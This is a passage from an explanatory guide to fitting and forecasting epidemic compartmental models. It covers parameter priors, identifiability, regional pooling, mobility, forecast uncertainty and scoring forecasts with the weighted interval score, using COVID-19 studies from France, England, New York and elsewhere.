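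Data from small populations are noisier still. *The signal is not flushed away* (2025), a study of the University of California, Irvine, found that wastewater often gave uncertain estimates of the reproduction number, R. In some cases, though, the wastewater data indicated weeks earlier than the case data that R was probably above 1. Models that include wastewater data still need to account for under-reporting. *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes* (2026), which links wastewater to hospitalisations, found in simulations that ignoring under-reporting biased the infection and hospitalisation parameters, and that the bias grew as under-reporting increased.

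Mobility data, usually from phones, give the modeller a shape for β(t). *Estimating the Effects of Public Health Measures by SEIR(MH) Model of COVID-19* uses them to represent the strength of lockdown in four European regions. A simple link is

β(t) = β₀ m(t)^k

where m(t) is movement as a share of its normal level. If movement halves in the example region, R falls from 2.1 to 1.05 with k = 1 and to 0.53 with k = 2. The epidemic grows in one case and collapses in the other, so the modeller has to estimate k from the epidemic data, and k may change when people start wearing masks or meeting outdoors. Birrell and colleagues built contact rates from Google mobility data, a time-use survey and school attendance, but kept a separate transmission factor that could vary over time to cover everything else.

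### Fixed values and priors

Clinical studies can supply the latent period, the time from symptoms to hospital admission and the length of stay. A modeller can fix a parameter at the published value, which treats it as exactly known, or give it a prior, which allows for error in the study and lets the regional data adjust the estimate.

The table shows the 95% intervals for R in the example region when the modeller fixes the latent period at 4 days and the infectious period at 5 days, and when the modeller instead gives them priors with 95% ranges of 3 to 5 days and 3 to 7 days.

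| Early growth rate (per day) | R, both periods fixed | R, both periods with priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 ± 0.027 | 1.8 to 2.5 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| 0.10 ± 0.005 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.4 |

Better counts make R look almost certain when the periods are fixed, but the interval stays fairly wide when the periods have priors, because early growth provides no further information about them. If the modeller had fixed the infectious period at 7 days when it was really 5, the more precise growth rate would have given an R of 2.3 to 2.5, which excludes the true value of 2.1.

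A mistake of this kind affected a major English study. Knock and colleagues set the mean time from infection to symptoms at 4.6 days and the mean time from symptoms to hospital at 4 days. Wood and Wit found that the paper cited for the first delay gave a mean of 5.5 days, and that the paper cited for the second gave 4 days as a median. Under the model's exponential distribution, a median of 4 days implies a mean of 5.8. Wood and Wit instead used 5.8 days from infection to symptoms, from a meta-analysis, and 6.5 days from symptoms to hospital, based on separate medians for men and women. With these longer delays, the infections behind a given day's admissions are estimated to have occurred almost four days earlier than in the original study.

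Four days matter a great deal when estimating whether lockdown brought R below 1. Knock and colleagues had estimated that R was well above 1 until the first lockdown. Their β(t) could change slope only on 12 chosen dates, and Wood and Wit also replaced it with a flexible curve. That change alone lowered the estimate of R on the eve of lockdown to around 1. With the longer delays as well, estimated R fell below 1 some days before lockdown. Wood and Wit acknowledge that their intervals are too narrow, because they too fixed most of the durations.

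A prior has more influence on the estimates when the modeller assumes more noise in the data. Knock and colleagues set the negative binomial parameter φ at 2 for hospital counts and deaths. Wood and Wit point out that, with 200 expected deaths, this means a standard deviation of about 140, compared with 14 under a Poisson distribution. With this much assumed noise, the data can barely correct a poor prior.

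### What to fit in New York City

Zhang, Ponce and colleagues (2021), in *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, describe step by step how they chose which parameters to fit. Their model of New York City had nine compartments and 11 unknown parameters. They used daily cases, hospitalisations and deaths from 29 February 2020 to 4 February 2021, and divided this period into seven stages at policy changes and other events.

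They first fixed six durations from published studies, along with the starting numbers. A structural test showed that perfect data would determine the other five parameters:

- β, the transmission rate
- p, the share of symptomatic people who go to hospital
- q, the share of hospital patients who die
- ε, the infectiousness of asymptomatic people relative to symptomatic ones
- δ, the share of infected people who develop symptoms

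Fitting all five parameters to the real data gave values for ε of 1.00 in the first stage, 0.05 in the third, 0.76 in the fourth and 0.00 in the fifth. A biological property of the virus could hardly change that much between stages. The Fisher information matrix showed that β, ε and δ were strongly correlated, so the data could not separate them, while p and q were nearly independent of the other parameters.

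Zhang and colleagues therefore had to fix two of the three parameters. They set ε and δ to the CDC's values of 0.75 and 0.6, respectively, rather than fixing β, because β depends on local policy and no outside study could supply it. The table shows how this affected the estimates.

| Stage | β, five parameters fitted | β, three fitted | p, five fitted | p, three fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no controls | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
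| 2: stay-at-home order | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3: mask mandate | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 5: indoor dining open | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The estimates of p barely changed, as expected from the matrix. The estimates of β now fell after the stay-at-home order and again after the mask mandate, which is more believable than a rise in the third stage. But these β estimates depend on the fixed values. If ε were 0.5 instead of 0.75, β would have to be 30% higher to give the same R under the model's formula.

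A more serious problem is that the main model treats every symptomatic infection as a reported case. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and tried an alternative with under-reporting in a supplement. The assumption probably explains why p falls from 0.41 to below 0.10. It is hard to believe that 41% of New Yorkers with symptoms went to hospital in March 2020. More likely, the city was testing few people who were not seriously ill, and p fell because testing expanded. Even if p passes every identifiability test, it probably doesn't measure the share of people with symptoms who went to hospital.

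### Pooling across regions

A modeller with data from several regions can fit each region separately or assume that all regions share the same parameters. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) calls these approaches "no pooling" and "complete pooling". Partial pooling lies between them. It uses a hierarchical model, in which each region's parameter values come from a common distribution, and the modeller estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the regions together.

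If that distribution is normal, with standard deviation d between regions, and a region's own data give an estimate with standard error s, the region's own estimate gets a weight of

d² / (d² + s²)

and the shared mean gets the rest. Suppose that R averages 2.1 across many regions with d = 0.2, and that three regions of different sizes each get an estimate of 2.8 from two weeks of their own data. With Poisson noise, s shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

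| Population | R from own data (95% interval) | Weight on own data | R after partial pooling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 2.8 ± 0.1 | 92% | 2.7 ± 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 55% | 2.5 ± 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 2.8 ± 1.6 | 6% | 2.1 ± 0.4 |

The smallest region gains most from partial pooling because its own counts provide so little information. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) likewise describes partial pooling as a way to stabilise estimates where observations are few, though pooling usually takes a lot of computation.

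The smallest region is also where pooling can do the most harm. If that region is a crowded city with a true R of 2.8, the pooled interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.5 excludes that value, while the wide interval from the city's own data included it. Pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the modeller has no reason to expect a higher R in one region than in another. If there is a reason, such as population density, the model should include it.

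Pooling data across regions cannot remove an error that all the regions share. If surveillance in every region misses three in four infections and the modeller assumes it misses half, fitting twelve regions instead of one will give a more precise estimate that is still wrong. But an antibody survey in one region can help estimate the share of infections missed in neighbouring regions, provided that they all test people in much the same way.

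### Twelve French regions

French researchers used partial pooling in their first model, from April 2020, which covered the 12 mainland regions and used confirmed cases and emergency-department visits. Each region had its own transmission rate, time from symptoms to hospital and initial number of infected people, drawn from shared distributions. The latent and infectious periods came from earlier studies, and a network of family doctors supplied the share of symptomatic cases that had been confirmed. Estimates of R before lockdown ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 but were too uncertain to establish real differences between regions. The researchers concluded that some regions had more cases mainly because their epidemics had started earlier.

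The model estimated that between 2.0% and 5.9% of people, depending on the region, would have been infected by 11 May. A revised version widened the range to 1.9–9.9%. *Estimating the burden of SARS-CoV-2 in France* (Salje et al.) puts the national figure at 4.4%, and *Virology, epidemiology, immunology and vaccine development of SARS-CoV-2* gives about 10% for the two worst-hit regions. The revised range fits these published figures better, but the published figures also come from models of hospital data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match with antibody surveys would be.

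Several of the same researchers later extended the work to 391 days, from March 2020 to March 2021, in *Using a population-based Kalman estimator to model the COVID-19 epidemic in France* (Collin, Hejblum and colleagues, 2023). They fitted daily admissions and hospital occupancy with a transmission rate that could change over time. They then used regression to relate that rate to ten measures, such as lockdowns, curfews and school closures, while adjusting for weather, new variants and vaccination. All ten measures were significantly associated with transmission.

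Pooling the 12 regions helped less than their number suggests because, as Collin and colleagues note, most measures began in all of them at nearly the same time. If something else, such as public alarm, changed across France in the same week that a measure began, data from 12 regions cannot separate the two effects much better than data from one region could.

### Seven English regions

Knock and colleagues fitted their model to each of the seven English regions separately, but used the same priors for hospital care in all of them. They based these priors on the records of 17,702 patients admitted between 18 March and 31 May 2020, from which they estimated lengths of stay and risks at each stage of treatment by age. The approach suits regions with millions of inhabitants, whose own data are informative enough to show real differences between them.

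Infection levels and fatality rates differed widely between regions. By 2 December 2020, an estimated 22.3% of Londoners had been infected (95% interval 19.4% to 25.4%), compared with 7.6% of people in the South West (5.4% to 10.2%). At the start of the first wave, 0.63% of infections in London were fatal, compared with 1.00% in England as a whole. London's younger population explains only part of this gap. Among people aged 80 and over outside care homes, an estimated 4.7% of infections were fatal in London and 10.7% in the North East and Yorkshire. Applying the national rate of 1.00% to London's deaths would have underestimated infections there by 37%.

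The separate fits also ignored travel between regions. Knock and colleagues argued that most movement stays within a region. Wood and Wit kept the same structure in their version and found that R seemed to rise at first in several regions far from London. They thought this was probably an artefact, because the model had to count infections that arrived from elsewhere as local transmission.

### Travel between regions

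A model can link regions by letting residents catch the infection from people elsewhere. The daily risk for a susceptible person in region i is then

β Σ m(i, j) I(j)/N(j)

where m(i, j) is the share of that person's contacts who are from region j, and the sum runs over all regions, including i itself. Seven regions have 42 such links between them and twelve have 132, far too many to estimate from case counts. Modellers therefore usually take the pattern from commuting data. *On the Use of Human Mobility Proxies for Modeling Epidemics* describes a model of this type, which leaves out all other travel.

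Links between regions matter most when a neighbour's epidemic is further ahead. Suppose the example region has 1,000 infectious people, its equally large neighbour has 10,000, and 1.5% of contacts cross the border, as in the Connecticut model. Residents then catch 63 infections a day from the neighbour and 414 from each other. Fitting a model without travel would treat all 477 as local spread and overestimate β by 14%. This error disappears once both regions have the same number of infectious people.

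Birrell, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstructing a spatially heterogeneous epidemic*, compared models of linked and separate regions using real data from the 2009 influenza pandemic. They divided England into four regions and fitted both models to 245 days of data on doctors' consultations, virus tests and antibody samples. One model linked the regions through commuting figures from the 2001 census. The other ignored travel but gave each region its own R and initial level of infection, with other parameters shared across regions.

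Both models gave an R of about 1.8. The model with separate regions fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and took less time to compute. Travel may still have had an effect, because the linked model had a single value for the initial level of infection, and Birrell and colleagues thought that making it more flexible would be the best way to improve the fit. Commuting was also a poor guide to the spread of a virus that passed mainly between schoolchildren.

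French data show a clearer role for commuting. *Commuter Mobility and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Charaudeau, Pakdaman and Boëlle, 2014) examined 25 epidemics of influenza-like illness and found that their spread across the country correlated strongly with the volume of commuting. The two studies are compatible because travel can determine when an epidemic reaches a region but have little effect on its course afterwards. Birrell and colleagues considered the linked model more useful for prediction early in a pandemic, since a separate model cannot estimate anything for a region until infections have begun there.

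## Turning a fitted model into a forecast

A fitted model describes transmission up to the last few days of data. To forecast, the modeller also has to assume how transmission will change after that, and a wrong assumption can ruin the forecast even if the model fits the past perfectly.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw one set of parameter values from the fit, along with the numbers of susceptible, latent and infectious people that it implies for today.
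2. Choose a path for β(t) up to the end of the forecast.
3. Run the equations forward along that path, with random infections if numbers are small.
4. Use the observation model to turn infections into an expected count for each future day, then draw a random count from the noise distribution.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and report quantiles for each day, such as the median and the limits that contain 95% of the simulated counts.

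Each set of parameter values drawn in step 1 has to be kept together because their errors are correlated. The latest case counts in the example region reflect infections from nine days ago, when there were 171 a day. If infections have grown at 0.10 per day since then, there are 420 today, compared with 351 if they have grown at 0.08. A parameter set with slower growth therefore also starts the forecast from a smaller epidemic.

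Quantiles calculated separately for each day suit planning for a particular date, but they understate the height of a peak. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, illustrate this with an imaginary island whose modellers know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000 infected people, but the peaks fall on different dates, so the daily ranges suggest a peak of only 2,000 to 3,000.

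Percentiles calculated separately for each day can understate the peak of an epidemic. In 500 simulations of Danish hospital admissions in 2020, which assumed that people would stop distancing, 67% of the curves peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of their peak. The share was 54% and 38% under two less pessimistic assumptions. Some excess over 25% is unavoidable, because the comparison uses each curve's highest day. A hospital planner should still ask for the quantiles of the peak itself, or for the share of simulations in which admissions stay above some level for 20 days in a row. The modeller can calculate both from the same simulations.

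### Where the uncertainty comes from

Errors in the growth rate compound. If the estimate is 0.02 per day too high, then after 28 days the forecast is too high by a factor of

e^(0.02 × 28) = 1.75

After 7 days the factor is only 1.15, which is hard to notice among noisy daily counts.

If nothing changes in the example region, daily cases rise from 44 today to 89 in a week and about 700 in four weeks. The table shows how far each source of error, on its own, could move the count from that central forecast. The ranges cover 95% of outcomes, given two weeks of past data with Poisson noise.

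| Source of error | After 7 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Current level of the epidemic | 0.84 to 1.18 times the forecast | 0.84 to 1.18 |
| Growth rate, uncertain by ±0.027 per day | 0.83 to 1.21 | 0.47 to 2.1 |
| β drifting by about 5% a day | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Poisson noise in the count | 0.79 to 1.21 | 0.93 to 1.07 |

Drift in β is the largest source of uncertainty in the longer forecast. Infections from the past nine days have not yet reached the case counts, so the modeller has to guess how β changed over those days as well as how it will change in the future. Noise matters less, but if the counts are overdispersed, it matters more than the table shows. With φ = 10, noise would give a range of about 0.5 to 1.7 after 28 days.

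The table leaves out errors in the model's structure, such as a missing age group or a wrong assumption about immunity. An interval from a single model cannot account for these errors, because every simulation uses the same equations.

Published intervals often leave out more than that. COVIDici, which forecast the number of intensive care patients in France's regions during 2021, produced intervals that were far too narrow. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) explains that these intervals covered only uncertainty about the model's expected occupancy, not everything that could affect a future observation. The Warwick team's published intervals had a similar weakness.

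### Why peaks are hard to predict

With constant transmission, the number of infectious people peaks when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R. Predicting the peak therefore requires R, but early data mainly provide the growth rate, which in the SIR model is β − γ.

In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) used New York City's case counts from 29 February to 14 March 2020 to demonstrate the problem. They fitted an SIR model under several assumptions about the share of infections reported. The last column here is calculated from their estimates of R.

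| Share reported (assumed) | β − γ (per day) | Infectious period | R | Infected by the end if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 | 1.3 hours | 1.03 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 6 hours | 1.14 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 15 hours | 1.39 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.62 | 4.2 days | 3.58 | 97% |

The growth rate barely changes between the rows, but the predicted epidemic ranges from a small outbreak to one that infects almost everyone. Melikechi and colleagues point out that outside evidence helps here, because an infectious period of a few hours is unrealistic.

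In one set of simulations, more data did not make estimates of R reliable. The 1,000 noisy datasets came from an epidemic with R = 3 in a city of ten million, and each ran until more than half the population had been infected. The estimates of R still ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day even in the first weeks, so estimates from real data might be more accurate.

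A milder case used data from the first 60 days, halfway to the peak, with every infection detected and 20% noise. Even the best statistical test would fail half the time to distinguish the true R of 3 from 2.2 or 6.7 if β and γ changed together. Such a mistake would make the predicted total number of infections wrong by 5% to 10% of the population and the predicted duration wrong by 10% to 20%.

Most of this theory concerns epidemics that peak because too few susceptible people remain, but the first COVID-19 wave usually peaked because people reduced their contacts. In Connecticut, the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked on 21 April 2020, although only about 5% of residents had caught the virus by June. Predicting the peak therefore meant predicting how much people would reduce their contacts.

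Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this kind of peak with an SIR model that moves susceptible people into confinement at rate q and lets them out at rate p. The reproduction number gradually falls from its starting value R₀ to

R₀ × p/(p + q)

If the reproduction number falls below 1, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it falls but stays above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues at a lower rate. The two cases look alike at first, so slowing growth does not prove that a peak is coming.

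A model fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into lockdown, matched the past closely but gave only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the measures in force. The 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The epidemic peaked around 18 April. However, Spain had closed non-essential businesses on 30 March, which the forecast did not assume, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

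Castro and colleagues argue that better data would not remove the uncertainty, since it persisted when they fitted noise-free data from the model itself. But their fitting method still allowed for noise, which makes that test less decisive. The fitted parameters also imply that people stayed infectious for an oddly long 48 days, probably because the official figures counted patients as active until someone recorded their recovery. The conclusion that small errors matter most when R is near 1 does not depend on these values.

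Passing the peak made the forecast only somewhat more certain. With data up to 9 May, the predicted date when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases still varied by about three months.

Even recognising a peak takes time. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak could not have been detected until 5 to 10 days after they happened. If new infections in the example region stopped growing today, reported cases would still climb from 44 to 105 over the next nine days.

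Chance also limits forecasts of very small outbreaks. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates that, in a simple random model with exactly known parameters, the standard deviation of the final outbreak size exceeds the mean when R is above about 0.4.

### Holding transmission at its latest value

The simplest assumption is that β will stay at its current value. The result is a projection, which describes what would happen under a stated assumption, though readers usually take it as a forecast of what will happen.

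COVIDici, for example, fitted a transmission factor to daily intensive-care admissions in each region and carried the recent value forward, while extending the last three weeks' trend in vaccinations. Massey and colleagues later compared its weekly forecasts from January to December 2021, for 13 regions and metropolitan France as a whole, with three statistical methods. The simplest repeated the latest occupancy, another used a regression on the previous 21 days, and the third combined two standard time-series models.

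| Median error in intensive-care occupancy (Massey and colleagues) | Two weeks ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Areas where COVIDici beat the repeated latest value | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Areas where the combined time-series models beat COVIDici | 5 of 14 | None |
| Areas where COVIDici beat at least one method | Not the main result | 7 of 14 |

These counts use a lenient 90% confidence level. At four weeks, ten of the 42 comparisons showed significant differences, all favouring COVIDici; chance alone would produce about two in its favour. But neighbouring regions went through the same waves, and the analysis treated successive weeks as independent, so the advantage is less certain than it appears from the count. Median errors also mostly reflect the quiet weeks between waves.

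COVIDici's forecasts had large errors at peaks and troughs, and were more accurate while a wave was declining than while it was growing. This is partly because intensive-care admissions lag changes in infections by about two weeks, so a model fitted only to admissions keeps projecting growth after transmission has fallen.

To test their Connecticut model, Morozova and colleagues fitted it to data up to each of five dates between May and December 2020, then ran it for two months with every changing parameter fixed at its latest value. These parameters included the transmission rate β, the share of infections that became severe and the length of hospital stay. The last two fell after the first wave, so the summer forecasts would still have been wrong even with a perfect prediction of β.

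Morozova and colleagues reported that accuracy improved as data accumulated and that the intervals were generally narrower when the epidemic was shrinking. They considered forecasts beyond two months less useful because they expected policy and behaviour to change. Even two months was long, because the estimated reproduction number started rising in mid-August and reached 1.45 by mid-October. A forecast that held transmission at its 1 September value therefore left out much of the increase.

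### Letting transmission drift

A modeller can instead continue the random walk used to fit past transmission, so that β moves a little each day in an unknown direction. The central forecast hardly changes, but the interval widens with time, as it should.

The size of the daily steps in β is usually estimated from past data. If those data cover a quiet period, the forecast interval will be too narrow to cover a lockdown. Even with steps of 5% a day, β is unlikely to fall below 0.60 times its current value within four weeks. During France's first lockdown, contacts per person fell from 12.7 a day to about 3.4, or 0.27 times normal, according to the mobility-based estimates in Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*.

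Mobility data can narrow the range by showing recent changes in contact before they appear in hospital figures. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes a model for Austin, Texas, that uses such data. Without mobility data, the model's forecasts were much less certain, but their intervals contained more of the outcomes. The researchers preferred the narrower forecasts because they were more informative during surges. The wider ones may be safer for a planner who needs to know the worst likely case.

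### Tying transmission to policy

Leaving β unchanged in a forecast ignores any lockdown or reopening that a government has announced. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* found 48 models that included behaviour, of which 16 changed transmission on policy dates without using data on what people did.

Forecasters may know the date a measure will start, but they don't know how large its effect will be. In the example region, the epidemic would still double every 15 days if the measure cut contacts by 30%, but would halve every 37 days if it cut them by 60%. Contacts can also change before the official dates. Phone data showed that close contact in Connecticut dropped about a week before the stay-at-home order and began to recover before the state lifted it.

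Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, measured the harm that wrong policy assumptions had done to their own projections. In the summer of 2020 they had projected diagnosed cases in 72 cities, provinces and other areas for 15 September to 31 October, to help choose sites for a vaccine trial. Their model, Covasim, simulates individuals instead of compartments, but it needs the same assumption about the future.

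The projections for most places covered five scenarios. One kept restrictions unchanged, and the others raised transmission by 10% or 20%, either 6 or 10 weeks after the data ended. Places with rising cases had similar scenarios with tighter restrictions. The lowest and highest of the five central projections served as the bounds.

The actual number of cases fell within the forecast bounds in only 27 of the 72 places, and 78% of the misses were underestimates. The researchers then checked 17 possible explanations. They counted a policy assumption as correct if restrictions had changed within a month of the modelled date.

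| Policy assumption (Houdroge and colleagues) | Within bounds | Outside bounds | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 26 | 49% |
| Incorrect | 2 | 19 | 10% |

After adjustment for other factors, a correct policy assumption multiplied the odds of success by 15. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain (95% interval 2.2 to 209) because only two projections with an incorrect assumption succeeded. Even with a correct assumption, about half of the projections failed.

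Some projections missed the true figure, and others included it only within bounds too wide to be useful. For Paris, the study projected that between 0.41% and 0.52% of residents would test positive over 30 days, but 3.70% did. The New York projection counted as a success because the true figure, 0.18%, fell between its bounds of 0.00% and 0.64%. But the projected number of infections there ranged from 741 to 416,358, which is too wide to be much help in choosing a trial site.

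### Letting transmission respond to the epidemic

People may also change their behaviour without being ordered to. Under the behavioural rule described earlier, growth in the example region stops at about 500 infections a day, compared with several thousand after four weeks of unchanged transmission. Infections would first overshoot that level, because deaths lag behind them.

A rule of this kind has a practical advantage over mobility data because nobody has mobility data for the future. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three behavioural models on the first COVID-19 wave. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour*, models with a built-in behavioural response often matched or beat the data-driven approach in nine regions, both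 in fitting past data and in forecasting.

But the way people respond to an epidemic can change. A thesis, *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, found that people's sensitivity to the state of the epidemic varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination coverage and signs of fatigue. A rule fitted to the first wave may therefore overestimate how cautious people will be in the third.

Mao and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a language model. For each person in a pre-pandemic French contact survey, the language model receives the person's age and list of daily contacts, along with the current restrictions and state of the epidemic, and selects which contacts the person would keep. The researchers combine these selections into contact rates between age groups, run a compartmental model for a week, and give the projected hospital admissions back to the language model for the next week's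 selections.

In 13 four-week forecasts of French hospital admissions, started a week apart between September and December 2020, the method had an average weighted interval score of 1,298 (lower is better), and its 95% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes. The same epidemic model with the latest mobility-based contacts held fixed scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. At one week ahead, the best statistical method was just as good.

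The largest errors came from forecasts begun on 12 and 26 October, just before France's second lockdown. The method assumed that restrictions would not change, so it could not account for the lockdown.

This evidence is promising but limited. The 13 forecasts overlap and cover one wave in one country, and the language model may have learned about that wave in training. Mao and colleagues withheld the dates and the name of the disease, and giving the model more or fewer clues made little difference, but they could not rule out that it already knew about the wave. The forecasting test also did not compare the language model with a simple rule in which contacts fall as admissions rise, so it does not show that a language model was needed.

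### Forecasts that change the outcome

Alessandro Vespignani, one of the researchers behind the comparison of behavioural models, points out in a Northeastern University article (2025) that an epidemic spreads differently if people act on the forecast, whereas opening umbrellas does not stop the rain. A published warning of full hospitals may lead officials to impose restrictions or residents to stay at home, so that the hospitals never fill up and the forecast looks wrong partly because people believed it.

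Massey and colleagues make a similar point about COVIDici's errors at peaks, and it applies whether or not COVIDici's own forecasts prompted the restrictions. The data cover only the epidemic with restrictions in place, so nobody can directly measure how much of the overestimate the restrictions explain.

This does not explain every failed forecast. The projections for the vaccine trial were used to choose trial sites, so they are unlikely to have changed behaviour across 72 places, yet most of the projections failed. A modeller can partly separate the causes of error by saving each forecast's assumptions and later rerunning it with the policies that governments actually adopted. Mao and colleagues did this for France and found average errors of 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four, which unforeseen policy changes cannot explain.

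## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A model with a flexible enough β(t) can match almost any past curve, so a good fit to past data doesn't show that the model can forecast. A fair test uses counts that the modeller had not seen when making the forecast, and the surest way to run one is to store each forecast, with its date, before anyone knows the outcome.

In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) scored forecasts that 13 teams made in autumn 2020. They deposited their evaluation rules in a public registry four days before the first forecasts. They later added two baselines and, on their website, stopped showing case forecasts more than two weeks ahead by default. Readers can check these changes against the original plan.

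The time a forecast was submitted also matters. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 3,555 weekly submissions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, including 230 that teams had sent or changed more than 24 hours after the deadline. The teams said they were correcting coding errors and had used only data available before the deadline. The delay probably made little difference, but a public timestamp is better evidence of what data a forecast could have used than a team's assurance.

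### What retrospective tests let in

A retrospective test forecasts weeks that are already over, so revised data can leak later information into the forecasts. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*. They forecast case rates in 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020, using recent cases and, in some models, another signal such as the share of doctor's visits for COVID-like symptoms. For each date, they used the version of the data available on that day.

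Repeating the analysis with the final, revised data made accuracy look up to 10% better. That is a large error, since even the best models beat a simple baseline by only about 20%. The ranking also changed. Two signals based on insurance claims did about equally well on the final data, but one did better on the original data because its recent values needed less revision.

Such a test requires old versions of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a US database whose "as of" feature returns the data that were available on a chosen date. A region without such a database can save a dated copy of its own figures every day.

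Fitting a model only to old data does not remove the modeller's knowledge of later waves. A modeller working in 2022 knows that a second wave came in winter and that governments imposed new lockdowns, and will naturally choose a model that allows for both. Held-out weeks are still useful for choosing a model, but the chosen model's forecasting record should start with the forecasts it makes after that choice.

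The evaluator also has to choose which version of the data to score against. Cramer and colleagues scored death forecasts against the data as they stood on 16 November 2021 and left out figures first published in the preceding two weeks, which might still change. They also excluded 11 negative weekly counts, which arose when health agencies removed deaths from their totals. Poland added 22,000 earlier cases to its record on 24 November 2020, and only two teams in the German-Polish study, both based in Poland, allowed for this. If the evaluator decides how to treat such a week after seeing the scores, that decision can change which team ranks first.

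### The interval score and the WIS

A forecast with intervals needs a score that takes account of both their width and their misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance from y to the interval is zero if y lies inside it. The penalty per unit of distance is 4 points for a 50% interval (α = 0.5) and 40 points for a 95% interval (α = 0.05), because y should rarely fall outside a 95% interval.

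The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS(α)] / (K + ½)

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) recommends these weights because, with many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approximates an established score for complete probability distributions. The WIS is in the same units as the data. If a forecast is a single number, its WIS is the absolute error.

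Suppose forecasts A and B both have a median of 100 cases. A has a 50% interval of 80 to 130 and a 95% interval of 50 to 200. B is less certain, with intervals of 60 to 180 and 20 to 400. With two intervals, K + ½ is 2.5.

| Step | A, if 110 occurs | B, if 110 occurs | A, if 220 occurs | B, if 220 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ × error of the median | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Score of the 50% interval | 50 | 120 | 50 + 4 × 90 = 410 | 120 + 4 × 40 = 280 |
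| The same × 0.25 | 12.5 | 30 | 102.5 | 70 |
| Score of the 95% interval | 150 | 380 | 150 + 40 × 20 = 950 | 380 |
| The same × 0.025 | 3.75 | 9.5 | 23.75 | 9.5 |
| Sum of the weighted parts | 21.25 | 44.5 | 186.25 | 139.5 |
| WIS (sum / 2.5) | 8.5 | 17.8 | 74.5 | 55.8 |

A scores better if 110 occurs, and B scores better if 220 occurs. If these were the only possible outcomes, A would have the better average score as long as 110 occurred more than about two-thirds of the time. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

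The score can also be split into penalties for interval width and for predicting too low or too high. When the observed value is 220, A's score of 74.5 consists of 6.5 for width and 68 for predicting too low. B's score of 55.8 consists of 15.8 for width and 40 for predicting too low. Averaged over many weeks, these parts show whether a model's forecasts are too wide, biased or overconfident.

The WIS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the same quantity that likelihood methods add up. It is also proper, but it can rank forecasts differently. In one example from Bracher and colleagues, forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. F gets the better logarithmic score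 because its wider distribution gives 190 a slightly higher probability. G gets the better (lower) WIS because it is closer to 190, scoring 88.9 against 105.3 for F, as corrected in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022).

Forecast G was more useful for planning hospital beds, though neither forecast was good. The drawback of the weighted interval score (WIS) is that it penalises a model only lightly for giving almost no probability to extreme outcomes.

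### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals, so 95% intervals should contain 95% of outcomes. It's easy to understand, but it ignores the width of the intervals. A forecaster could achieve exactly 95% coverage by giving an interval from zero to the whole population for 19 weeks out of 20 and an interval that can't contain the outcome for the other week.

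Real forecasts show a milder version of this problem. In the German-Polish study, the 95% intervals of a standard time-series method contained all ten outcomes for Polish cases one week ahead, while those of a model called EpiNow2 contained only seven. EpiNow2's intervals were too narrow, but its forecasts were much closer to the outcomes overall, with an average WIS of 7,041 compared with 14,100 for the time-series method.

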